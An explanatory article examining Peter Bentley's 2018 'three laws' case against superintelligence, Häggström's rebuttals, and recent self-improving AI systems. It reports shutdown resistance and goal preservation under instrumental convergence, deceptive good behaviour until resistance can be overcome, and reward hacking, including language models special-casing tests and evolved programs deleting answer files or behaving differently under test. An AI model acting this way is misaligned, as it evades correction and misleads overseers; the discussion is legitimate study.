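# Peter Bentley's arguments against superintelligence and singularity scenarios

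## Bentley's position and the theory he rejects

Peter J. Bentley is a British computer scientist at University College London who works on evolutionary computation. Programs in this field copy natural selection. They generate many candidate solutions to a problem, score them, keep the better ones, and vary and recombine those to make the next generation. Bentley finished his doctorate at 24, with a thesis on evolving the shapes of solid objects. He has written over 300 scientific papers and nine books, five of them popular science, according to Autodesk Research's *Peter Bentley*. He also answers readers' questions for the magazine BBC Science Focus.

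Bentley argued at a European Parliament seminar in October 2017 that superintelligent AI will never appear. He set out his reasons the following March in "The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence: Dispelling Common Myths", one of four opinion essays in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The collection is also available in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018).

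### The theory of an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI with the flexibility and full range of cognitive abilities that people associate with human intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, contrasts it with narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks. (Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, sat on the Brussels panel with Bentley and became his sharpest critic.) Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wilks (2019), uses the word for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else.

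An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding gives the usual reason for expecting the rise to be fast, which is that humans no longer slow progress down once machines do the designing. The singularity is the supposed point at which such an explosion makes the future unpredictable or puts it beyond human control. Bishop, who doubts that it will come, describes it in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* as a tipping point at which machines can outsmart people. Häggström uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms.

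In 1951, Alan Turing worried that a thinking machine might think better than its makers (Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, later proposed how this could happen. In a 1965 passage that Floridi quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

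Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this idea in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9994, the series ends after about 1,700 improvements, since the total is 1/(1 − *k*), but if *k* is 1.0006, it never ends. A tiny difference in the AI's ability around the threshold of *k* = 1 would therefore produce an enormous difference in the result. Bostrom gave the fullest version of the theory in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, calls highly influential. The combined argument runs as follows.

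1. Superintelligence is possible in principle. Evolution is unlikely to have hit on the best arrangement of matter for thinking when it produced the human brain, Häggström argues in his chapter of the 2018 collection, so better arrangements exist, and a computer could simulate one. Defenders of the theory hold this with some confidence.
2. People will at some point build AGI. This they offer as plausible, with the date wide open. Häggström allows for decades, centuries or never.
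3. AI that is good enough at designing AI sets off an intelligence explosion. Good thought this certain and Yudkowsky thought it likely. Bostrom treats it as one scenario among several, as Häggström points out, though he expects a quick transition if one comes at all.
4. The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with more or less any final goal, a final goal being what an agent wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky's wording, in a list of premises that the economist Caplan (2016) published, speaks of "any compact goal", roughly one with a short description. This is a claim of possibility only. It leaves open how likely a clever machine is to have bad goals, and denies that cleverness would by itself rule them out.
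5. Instrumental convergence: some means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different final goals are likely to seek them. The standard examples are self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. This one is a claim about likelihood.
6. A superintelligence whose final goals leave out human welfare would therefore tend to take control and resources that people need. Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the site of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: people have very little ability to choose where AIs steer the future, and most of the available directions are bad.

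Bostrom's best-known illustration is a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it until it undergoes an intelligence explosion and turns the planet, including its people, into paperclips. Häggström, who retells the story in the collection, stresses that it is a deliberate caricature. The story illustrates the theory's claim that an AI could cause such a catastrophe even if neither it nor its makers were malicious.

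### The Brussels seminar and the 2018 report

The seminar, "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?", took place on 19 October 2017 under the European Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA). Boucher and Lawrie (2017) summarised it for the Parliament in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*

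The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the main lecture, on the evidence that human life is getting better, and dismissed the catastrophic scenarios, arguing that nobody has to build a machine with such foolish goals. Bentley argued that AI is good at specific tasks and will never have the general intelligence to threaten humanity. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, defended conditional optimism, arguing that the benefits could be enormous if people get through the technical, ethical and political difficulties. Häggström held that the chance of disaster may be small and is poorly understood, but that everyone must take it seriously because so much is at stake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted to replace the debate between optimism and pessimism with risk management, including international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

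All but Pinker then wrote up their positions for the report, which the Parliament released on 26 March 2018. Pinker instead endorsed the report, calling it a "superb collection, from real experts" in the version of his endorsement printed in Boucher's (2018) *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*.

Pinker and Bentley argued on the same side that day, but Häggström noticed that they had rejected different parts of the theory. Pinker disputed that a superintelligence would do anything dangerous, while Bentley disputed that one would ever exist.

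### Bentley's thesis and his three laws

Bentley makes a much stronger claim than the many AI researchers who have said that superintelligence is a long way off. At the seminar, he said of superintelligence, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge" (transcribed from the video by Häggström). This claim covers all future research, so even good evidence that AGI is fifty years away would not support it.

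The essay begins by dividing AI into real and fictional kinds. In Bentley's account, real AI consists of hundreds of types of specialised software, each built for its own problem, such as the speech recognition in Siri, banks' fraud detection and the number-plate readers that police use. He compares these to gears and springs, and says a broken gear can ruin the product it is in but cannot turn into a killer robot. Fictional AI is the superintelligent general kind that wipes everyone out. The division described the software of 2018 fairly well, but it is a weak argument against the theory, whose defenders agreed that no AGI existed and were asking what people might build later.

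Most of the argument is in three "myths" and the law that Bentley sets against each.

| The myth | Bentley's law |
|---|---|
| An AI that modifies itself will become superintelligent. | First law: intelligence arises and grows only under pressure from new challenges. |
| With enough neurons, computers or memory, an AI will be more intelligent than people. | Second law: intelligence needs a structure suited to each kind of problem. |
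| Because computer speed keeps doubling, AI will become exponentially more intelligent. | Third law: every gain in intelligence needs comprehensive testing, whose cost can grow exponentially. |

Bentley is more careful in writing than he was when speaking. He says flatly that there will be no runaway AI and no singularities, but he calls AI an extremely difficult goal, which is a weaker claim than that general intelligence is impossible. He even describes how developers would have to pursue it, by giving the system harder and more varied challenges, devising new algorithms to meet them, and keeping what works. He writes that testing *may* set practical limits. If all three laws hold, they support the view that progress will be slow and that every step will require human effort. That would count heavily against an intelligence explosion, but it would not rule out a superintelligence that thousands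 of engineers build gradually over a century. Häggström mentions such a gradual widening of what machines can do as one possible route to AGI.

Bentley also argues that even if the laws fail and people could create a superintelligence, "there is no evidence" that it would ever wish to harm them. He expects AI to develop alongside its makers and to fit their needs, as crops, livestock and pets have done, and he observes that cats and dogs are not plotting to kill anyone. This conflicts with the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI could cause harm without wishing to. Häggström was indignant because he had explained the theory at the seminar with Bentley in the room, and Bentley's essay cites the book in which he sets it out. Bentley may have had a good objection to the theory, but his essay does not contain one. The pets are weak support for his view because breeders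 shaped them over many generations while remaining far cleverer than the animals.

### Whether builders know best

Bentley opens the essay by complaining that politicians, philosophers and entrepreneurs all have opinions on AI, but the public seldom hears from "the people who understand AI the most", by which he means the computer scientists and engineers who build and test it. He counts himself among them. If they also understand its future best, then a sceptical engineer's view carries more weight than a worried philosopher's, and much of the case for concern loses credibility before anyone has examined it.

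Häggström answered that building AI and forecasting it are different skills, and that people rarely treat farmers as the authorities on the future of agriculture. The comparison is a little unfair, because a builder knows how much work the last advance took, and that is relevant to forecasting. Bentley's chief argument at the seminar was that every advance takes hard work, a new algorithm solves only one problem, and returns diminish after quick early gains.

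Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (October 2017) questions how much that experience reveals about what comes next. Researchers say that AGI is decades off because they do not know how to build it, and because present systems take so much effort and still do stupid things. Häggström (2017), in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, pointed out that all of this would probably still be true very shortly before a breakthrough, so it is poor evidence that no breakthrough is near. Yudkowsky also cited historical cases. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Two anecdotes do not give an error rate, but these are strong evidence as anecdotes go, because both men were misjudging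 their own work.

Bentley's own example shows an error in the opposite direction, and it doesn't support his argument either. He quotes Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, who in 1961 expected something close to the robot of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Shannon was wrong even though he was a builder himself. Bentley also says that "we are terrible at predicting the future", world experts included, and admits in a footnote that researchers do not know why some of their best methods work. These remarks are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with certainty about what researchers will never achieve.

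Surveys find that AI researchers are themselves divided over catastrophic scenarios, and Häggström named two prominent researchers, Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan, who take such scenarios seriously. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, which counts against the view that only outsiders worry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, joined them publicly in 2023. He had just announced his resignation from Google when he told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "But I think they soon may be" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

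Häggström is not neutral about Bentley. In his account of the seminar, he complained that Bentley had interrupted, hogged the microphone and pulled faces while others spoke, and his review of the essay is scathing throughout. His point about expertise is still sound. When people with equal experience of building AI reach opposite conclusions, that experience cannot settle the matter, so Bentley's three laws have to be judged on their merits.

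### Bentley since 2018

There is little public record of Bentley's later views on superintelligence. In 2020 he published a popular book of ten short lessons on AI and robotics. Its AbeBooks description lists chapters on language, emotional intelligence, unpredictable environments and imagination, and mentions the technology's "remarkable implications for our species", but does not mention superintelligence. His listed research from 2022 and 2023 concerns evolutionary search and computer-aided design.

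"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", a 2020 paper Bentley co-wrote with many others, bears indirectly on the dispute. It collects stories of evolving programs that satisfied the literal scoring rule but defeated its purpose. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a way of walking grew very tall and fell over, which covered the distance just as well. None of these programs was remotely superintelligent, but the stories show how easily an optimiser can meet its stated goal without doing what its designer intended, a possibility Bentley's essay treats lightly.

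Science Focus' *Dr Peter Bentley* lists his recent magazine pieces, which cover AI in the film industry, brain implants, deepfakes and many subjects unrelated to AI. None of the titles concerns superintelligence. The closest thing to a forecast is his undated answer, written after ChatGPT's release, to a reader who asked how close we are to mass-producing humanoid robots. In Science Focus' *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, he grants that recent advances in deep learning have excited people, but notes that much of the car industry promised full autonomy by 2020 and that almost every manufacturer has since given up. He writes that humanoid robots are "well beyond the horizon" because they face more varied surroundings than cars do and immense safety problems.

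The reasoning there is close to that of the 2018 essay and also stresses variety and safety, but the conclusion is milder and concerns robots' bodies. Bentley has not publicly withdrawn the claim that superintelligence will never emerge, but he does not seem to have repeated it.

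## Whether intelligence grows only under challenge

Bentley aims his first law at the idea of an AI that keeps rewriting itself until nobody can control it. He presents it as a finding of artificial life, the field that studies evolution and other lifelike processes inside computers. The argument in his chapter of the collection by Bentley and colleagues is short, and comes down to this:

1. Intelligence is costly, so without a pressing need for it, it is a waste of time and effort.
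2. It therefore arises and grows only where problems are varied and unpredictable, and where survival depends on solving them.
3. An AI meets such problems only if people supply them and reward it for success.
4. So no AI will run away by modifying itself. It will become only as intelligent as people push it to be.

Bentley gives the example of a number-plate reader. Even if somebody added a process that let the program modify itself, he argues, it would never become more intelligent unless it met a new and complex challenge. That is surely right about number-plate readers. He sees the same pattern in nature, where most challenges do not require a brain, few organisms evolved one, and fewer still evolved a very complex one.

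Biology supports Bentley's point that intelligence takes a lot of energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal whose larger brain does not bring it enough extra food or offspring will lose out to one with a smaller brain. An AI does not have to meet its own energy needs, because a company buys and runs the computers. The company will pay for more intelligence than any present task requires if it expects to sell it. The rarity of complex brains therefore shows that intelligence is seldom worth its energy in the wild. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to build on purpose, since evolution has also hardly ever produced wheels, which people build easily.

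The link between growth and pressure is sounder. A machine-learning system improves because a training process scores its output and uses the score to adjust the system. But abilities can extend well beyond the problems that produced them. Humans can do number theory, though no early human's survival depended on it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of feathers, which according to a leading theory first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds to fly. An AI could likewise develop abilities that its makers never trained it for.

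The pressure can also come from a goal. Under instrumental convergence, an AI that makes plans has a reason to improve itself whatever its goal, because a more intelligent version would be better at achieving it. This does not apply to the number-plate reader, which makes no plans. Häggström sets out the reasoning in his own chapter of the collection, but leaves open whether the repeated self-improvement would be fast enough to count as an explosion. That depends on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier or harder.

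### Who supplies the problems

Bentley gives evidence that intelligence needs challenges to grow. His conclusion also requires that only people can supply those challenges, but he does not argue for this. If a machine can find or make its own challenges, his first law would not prevent an intelligence explosion and may even describe how one would continue.

Evolution is an awkward case for Bentley because its problems came from predators, rivals, parasites and the weather rather than from a person who set them. Lehman and colleagues point out that each new way of living tends to open others, for instance by giving predators something new to eat. They also describe artificial-life experiments with no scoring rule, in which digital organisms compete for processor time or for memory to copy themselves into. So some of the challenges in the field Bentley cites come from competitors.

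DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just published its work on AlphaGo Zero when the Brussels seminar took place. The program was given only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the challenge rose as its play improved. However, people had chosen the game and written the rules, and Go is a very limited environment.

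### Systems that train or rewrite themselves

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to programming by having a single language model both set problems and solve them. The model had to predict a short program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit a set of examples. A Python interpreter ran the code, rejected faulty problems and checked the answers.

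The reward for setting problems does the job that Bentley assigned to people. The model attempts each new problem several times. If *r* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is 1 − *r*, except that it is zero when *r* is 0, so trivial and impossible problems both bring no reward. The reward is 0.9 for a problem that the model solves one time in ten, and 0.1 for one that it solves nine times in ten. As the model improves, the reward for its old problems falls, and only harder ones bring a high reward.

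The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The coding version's average on standard programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems people selected. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points even though every training problem was about code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI gains only the abilities people press it to gain. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

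The results were weaker for a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1, which improved by only 3.2 points and finished behind a rival trained on human-selected problems. The name "Absolute Zero" also overstates the system's independence. People supplied the Python checker, the three types of problem, the reward rule and a model already pretrained on human writing. Apart from one seed program that returns its input, they supplied no training problems, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without the seed.

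The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the AI in Bentley's first myth, since it rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with trials. They began with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The procedure then repeats these steps:

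1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring so far. Even weak agents keep some chance, because a poor design may turn out to be a stepping stone.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes that feature into its own code.
3. The new agent takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

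After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added features to themselves, including better editing tools and a form of peer review. Runs did worse when the agent making the changes stayed the same or when there was no archive.

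These results show why the number-plate reader is a misleading example. Getting better at reading plates doesn't make a program better at rewriting itself, but getting better at programming does, at least to some extent. Zhang and colleagues built their system on that assumption. Häggström argued in 2021 that AI may not need the full range of human abilities before it starts to improve itself, because the key ability is probably constructing advanced AI.

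This system also relied heavily on people. Its most important component, the underlying language model, stayed frozen, so the system improved only its tools and working methods. People had made both sets of tests, and the system could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Later work has loosened that last restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a whole.

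AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, belongs to Bentley's own field of evolutionary computation. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator written by people scores the results, and an evolutionary procedure decides which versions to build on. Working on problems that people chose, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent.

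A defender of Bentley could fairly reply that people set up all of these systems and that none of them ran away. The systems also work on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether a research question is worth ten years of work, and self-made challenges may be much less useful there. This argument is better than the first law, but different from it. The theory of an intelligence explosion requires that, beyond some point, the next step does not depend on people. It never required an AI to start from nothing, and Good's ultraintelligent machine also had human builders. Zhao's group did not write the problems and Zhang's group did not write the improvements, so the claim that only people can supply the challenges is false as a general rule. How far such loops can go before they stall remains open.

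In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström cites two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who think that AIs may be the leading developers of AI within a few years. They forecast that companies could then put hundreds of thousands or even millions of digital researchers to work, and that superintelligence might follow within months. Small gains on coding tests are far from establishing this forecast.

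Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached a conclusion close to Bentley's but argued for it more carefully. He modelled an agent that predicts its environment by Bayesian reasoning, adjusting the probabilities of its beliefs as evidence comes in, and argued that there are important limits to how much it can improve its predictions through self-modification alone. This is plausible, because an agent learns no new facts about the world by rewriting its own code. But an AI that can also read, run experiments and acquire more computers does not rely on self-modification alone.

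### What evolution implies about speed

Bentley infers from evolution that intelligence comes only slowly and painfully. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson. Natural selection cannot plan a design several steps ahead, and it has to work through small changes, each of which must be useful on its own. It still produced human intelligence, so engineers who can think ahead, borrow ideas and start again from scratch might do so much faster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also argued from human ancestry: brains more than tripled in size within a few million years, and evolution did not need exponentially more time or selection for each further gain in ability.

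Yudkowsky's reading explains better than Bentley's why natural history is a poor guide to the speed of engineering. But it has its own weakness. Any species able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was, so we can't infer much about the difficulty from the fact that it happened here. Evolution also acted on vast numbers of animals at once. The evidence from evolution makes rapid progress conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely.

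### Crops, pets and harm without hostility

Bentley's second evolutionary argument compares AI with crops and pets, and is meant to hold even if the first law fails. He suspects that people expect violence from AI because they have seen how other people behave, and he points out that an AI would not have a human mind. He thinks AI will eventually fit so closely into people's lives that it would no more wish to kill them than to kill itself.

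Bentley is right that human aggression is a bad model for AI, and Häggström would agree. In the theory Häggström defends, an AI needs no aggression to have a reason to resist being switched off. With almost any final goal, it can work out that it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running. Häggström stressed that nobody has to program this in. He was answering Pinker, who had asked why anyone would be so stupid as to do so, but the point applies equally to Bentley. The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to protect its goal. If an AI built to make paperclips considers a worthier goal, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and will keep the goal it has.

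Lehman's collection includes a small example of a program doing harm without hostility. In 1997, students at the University of Texas entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by opening with a move very far away. Its opponents expanded their internal model of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The program had no concept of a crash, so it could not have wished to cause one. It evolved to make this move because selection rewarded only winning.

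Much more capable systems have since behaved similarly. When developers reward a language model for code that passes a set of tests, the model sometimes writes code that detects those tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the underlying fault. That code may harm people who rely on it, even though the training did not reward harm.

The collection bears even more directly on the comparison with breeding. Lehman and colleagues first posted it in March 2018, the same month the Parliament released Bentley's essay. The organisers chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, including Bentley. His co-authorship does not commit him to any view about superintelligence. But Lehman and colleagues liken the usual method of digital evolution to animal breeding, and describe how often researchers got something other than what they wanted.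 They suggest that this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users.

The program GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and every other candidate received perfect scores.

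Charles Ofria's case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to breed safe AI. To stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test environment always presented the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

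These organisms were tiny programs without intentions. Häggström warns that a superintelligence with unwelcome goals would have a reason to do something similar deliberately, behaving well until it could overcome all resistance. Breeders select for what they can observe, which in Ofria's experiment was good behaviour during the test.

The organisers picked the most striking anecdotes, so these don't show how often such failures occur. The researchers usually found the trick and closed the loophole, which gives some support to Bentley's picture of patient engineers correcting their work. But this kind of correction requires engineers who can spot what has gone wrong and are free to try again. Bentley offers his pets as reassurance about a superintelligence, where neither condition can be taken for granted.

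Yudkowsky and Soares take this argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, not people whose main desire is to pass on their genes. In the ancestral environment, acting on those desires tended to spread genes anyway. That changed when people became clever enough to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's drives to diverge from its training goals in the same way, because training also selects for results without determining which inner drives produce them.

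Dogs are the natural counterexample. Breeders wanted friendly animals and mostly got them, and AI developers resemble breeders more than they resemble natural selection, since they have a purpose in mind and can change the training when they dislike the outcome. But no breed of dog has gained new options on the scale of contraception. The human case shows that selection for one outcome can produce minds that want another. That is enough to invalidate Bentley's inference from tame animals to a harmless superintelligence, though it does not show that every AI will end up with such a mismatch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

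## Whether every problem needs its own design

An AI that finds its own challenges still needs a design that can meet them, which is the subject of Bentley's second law. He is answering unnamed commentators who reason that a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so a machine with a trillion simulated ones will be cleverer. In his chapter of the collection by Bentley and colleagues, he replies that the organisation of neurons matters more than their number. Brains use different structures to process vision, move muscles and store memories. He argues that no single structure suits every problem, so each new kind of problem needs a new algorithm, which engineers must add without breaking the old ones. They must also work by trial and error, because no mathematics predicts what a new structure will be able to do. On this argument, more neurons or faster chips would not produce general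 intelligence.

Biology supports this up to a point. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, is wired very differently from the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Size seems to help too, but Vijay Balasubramanian says in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that it is "very likely" that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns.

The cortex fits the law less well. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT reported rerouting visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part organised itself to process images, and the ferrets responded to lights as things they saw. Children also learn to read with brain tissue that evolved for other purposes, because writing is only about five thousand years old and evolution has had no time to produce a structure for it. Bentley mentions that brains can reassign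 regions after damage, but only as another ability that engineers cannot yet copy. This ability is also evidence that a single structure can learn jobs it was not designed for.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Bentley's main mathematical support is a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take a finite set of places to look, each holding one of finitely many values, and let a function *f* record which value is where. A search method opens the places one at a time without repeats, and may choose the next place in the light of what it has found so far. Let *d* be the sequence of values it has found after *m* openings. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods *a* and *b*,

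Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. Every sequence of findings is equally common under both methods, so no method is better on average, however one scores the findings. Wolpert had proved a counterpart for learning in 1996. Averaged over all possible rules that might lie behind the data, every learner makes the same number of errors on cases it has not seen.

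An example with three boxes shows how this works. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible labellings, and the aim is to find a 1. Seven of the labellings contain one. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it holds a 1 in four of those seven. In two others, the searcher finds the first 1 in the second box opened, and in the last, in the third. The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 7 = 11/7, or about 1.57 openings, whatever order the searcher uses. The searcher also can't learn what an unopened box holds from the boxes already opened. Someone who has found a 0 in the left-hand and middle boxes knows that the labelling is 000 or 001, and has no reason to favour either.

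If only 001, 011 and 111 can occur, a searcher who starts with the right-hand box always finds a 1 on the first try. One who works from the left opens three, two and one boxes respectively, an average of 2. The searcher can now also learn about unopened boxes, since a 1 in the left-hand box means that the other two also hold a 1.

Häggström relied on this difference when he called the theorem an "utter triviality". In a world without structure, nobody can do better than brute force, but the actual world has structure, so the result does not apply to it. He had made the same objection a decade earlier against William Dembski, a creationist who used the theorem to cast doubt on evolution. If the theorem ruled out a superintelligence, it would also rule out the human brain, which learned to do algebra and fly aircraft without a new structure for each. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a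 page on the forum LessWrong, also argues that AGI has to perform well only in our universe.

In 2001 Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley made the objection precise. They showed that the equal averages hold for a set of equally likely problems only if every reshuffling of each problem is also in the set. The three-labelling world fails this condition because reshuffling 001 gives 010, which cannot occur.

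Häggström dismisses the theorem a little too quickly, though. If the possible labellings had been 100, 110 and 111, starting from the right would have been the bad strategy. Structure helps a searcher only if the searcher's assumptions match it. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that his results are not limited to the case where all problems are equally likely. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, as many ways of weighting the problems favour one as favour the other. So Bentley's point holds in part, because every learner needs suitable assumptions.

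The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that every problem needs its own algorithm. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) distinguish the learning procedure from the model it uses, which contains the assumptions. Many standard procedures are generic, so a user can change the model and keep the procedure. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, "The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning", that one set of assumptions may also serve a great many problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all the datasets the theorem averages over are close to random noise and can't be produced by a short program, whereas real data usually can. Goldblum's group found that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity.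 Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and even language models with random, untrained parameters favoured simple sequences.

Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT has proposed a reason why general-purpose learners might work on so many real-world problems. A function that a computer can calculate efficiently must break down into simple steps that each depend on only a few inputs, and deep networks have the same layered form. The group argues that without such structure, no learner with finite data could generalise. The theory is still under development, but Bentley's reading of No Free Lunch would leave the success of these learners unexplained.

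Bentley also wrote that a new algorithm is necessary for the *most effective* intelligence, and with that qualification he is often right. For example, a dedicated chess program will beat a general language model at chess. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not be the best possible program in every field, and it could run the chess program itself.

### What no program can check

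Bentley uses two more theorems from the theory of computation. Turing proved that no program can take an arbitrary program and input and always determine correctly whether the program will stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it always returns a correctly sorted list.

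Bentley concludes from Rice's theorem that an AI able to modify itself could never tell, without empirical tests, whether a change works in every case. This is a mistake, because the theorem rules out a single checker for all programs but allows proofs about individual programs. For example, a program might count down from a whole number *n* and stop at zero. Each step lowers the number by one and it can't fall below zero, so the program stops for every *n*. This proof covers infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do. Proofs are also possible for software in practical use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

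An AI redesigning itself can also choose which changes to make. It can skip any change it cannot verify, or accept one that is probably an improvement. Human engineers face the same limit, since any checking procedure they could write down is an algorithm and therefore subject to Rice's theorem, yet they have been improving their software for seventy years.

A related argument is better than Bentley's. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian or giving good advice. Developers do depend on tests for abilities like these, but because the goal is vague, not because of the halting problem.

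### Whether anyone trusted in computing power alone

In his second and third myths, Bentley attributes to his opponents a faith in hardware, either in large numbers of neurons or in Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of computing power. Häggström called this a "silly straw man" and wrote that no serious thinker, not even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, believed computing power would be enough by itself. In January 2019 he made the same complaint about the Swedish philosopher Hans Ruin, who had attributed the belief to Bostrom and to the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Häggström, the common view is that superintelligence requires the right software, and that more computing power improves the chances of finding it.

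This is a fair description of Bostrom and Tegmark, and Bentley's charge is hard to defend because he names no one. Yet within a few years, serious people were defending a view much closer to the "myth". The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods with researchers' own knowledge built in. In 2021 Häggström himself noted that the language model GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 through "brute-force upscaling" alone. He wrote that nobody knew the limit of this approach, and that it was legitimate to ask whether further scaling might make AI better than people at controlling the world.

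GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many. Both were transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without a new algorithm for each task, which the second law seemed to rule out.
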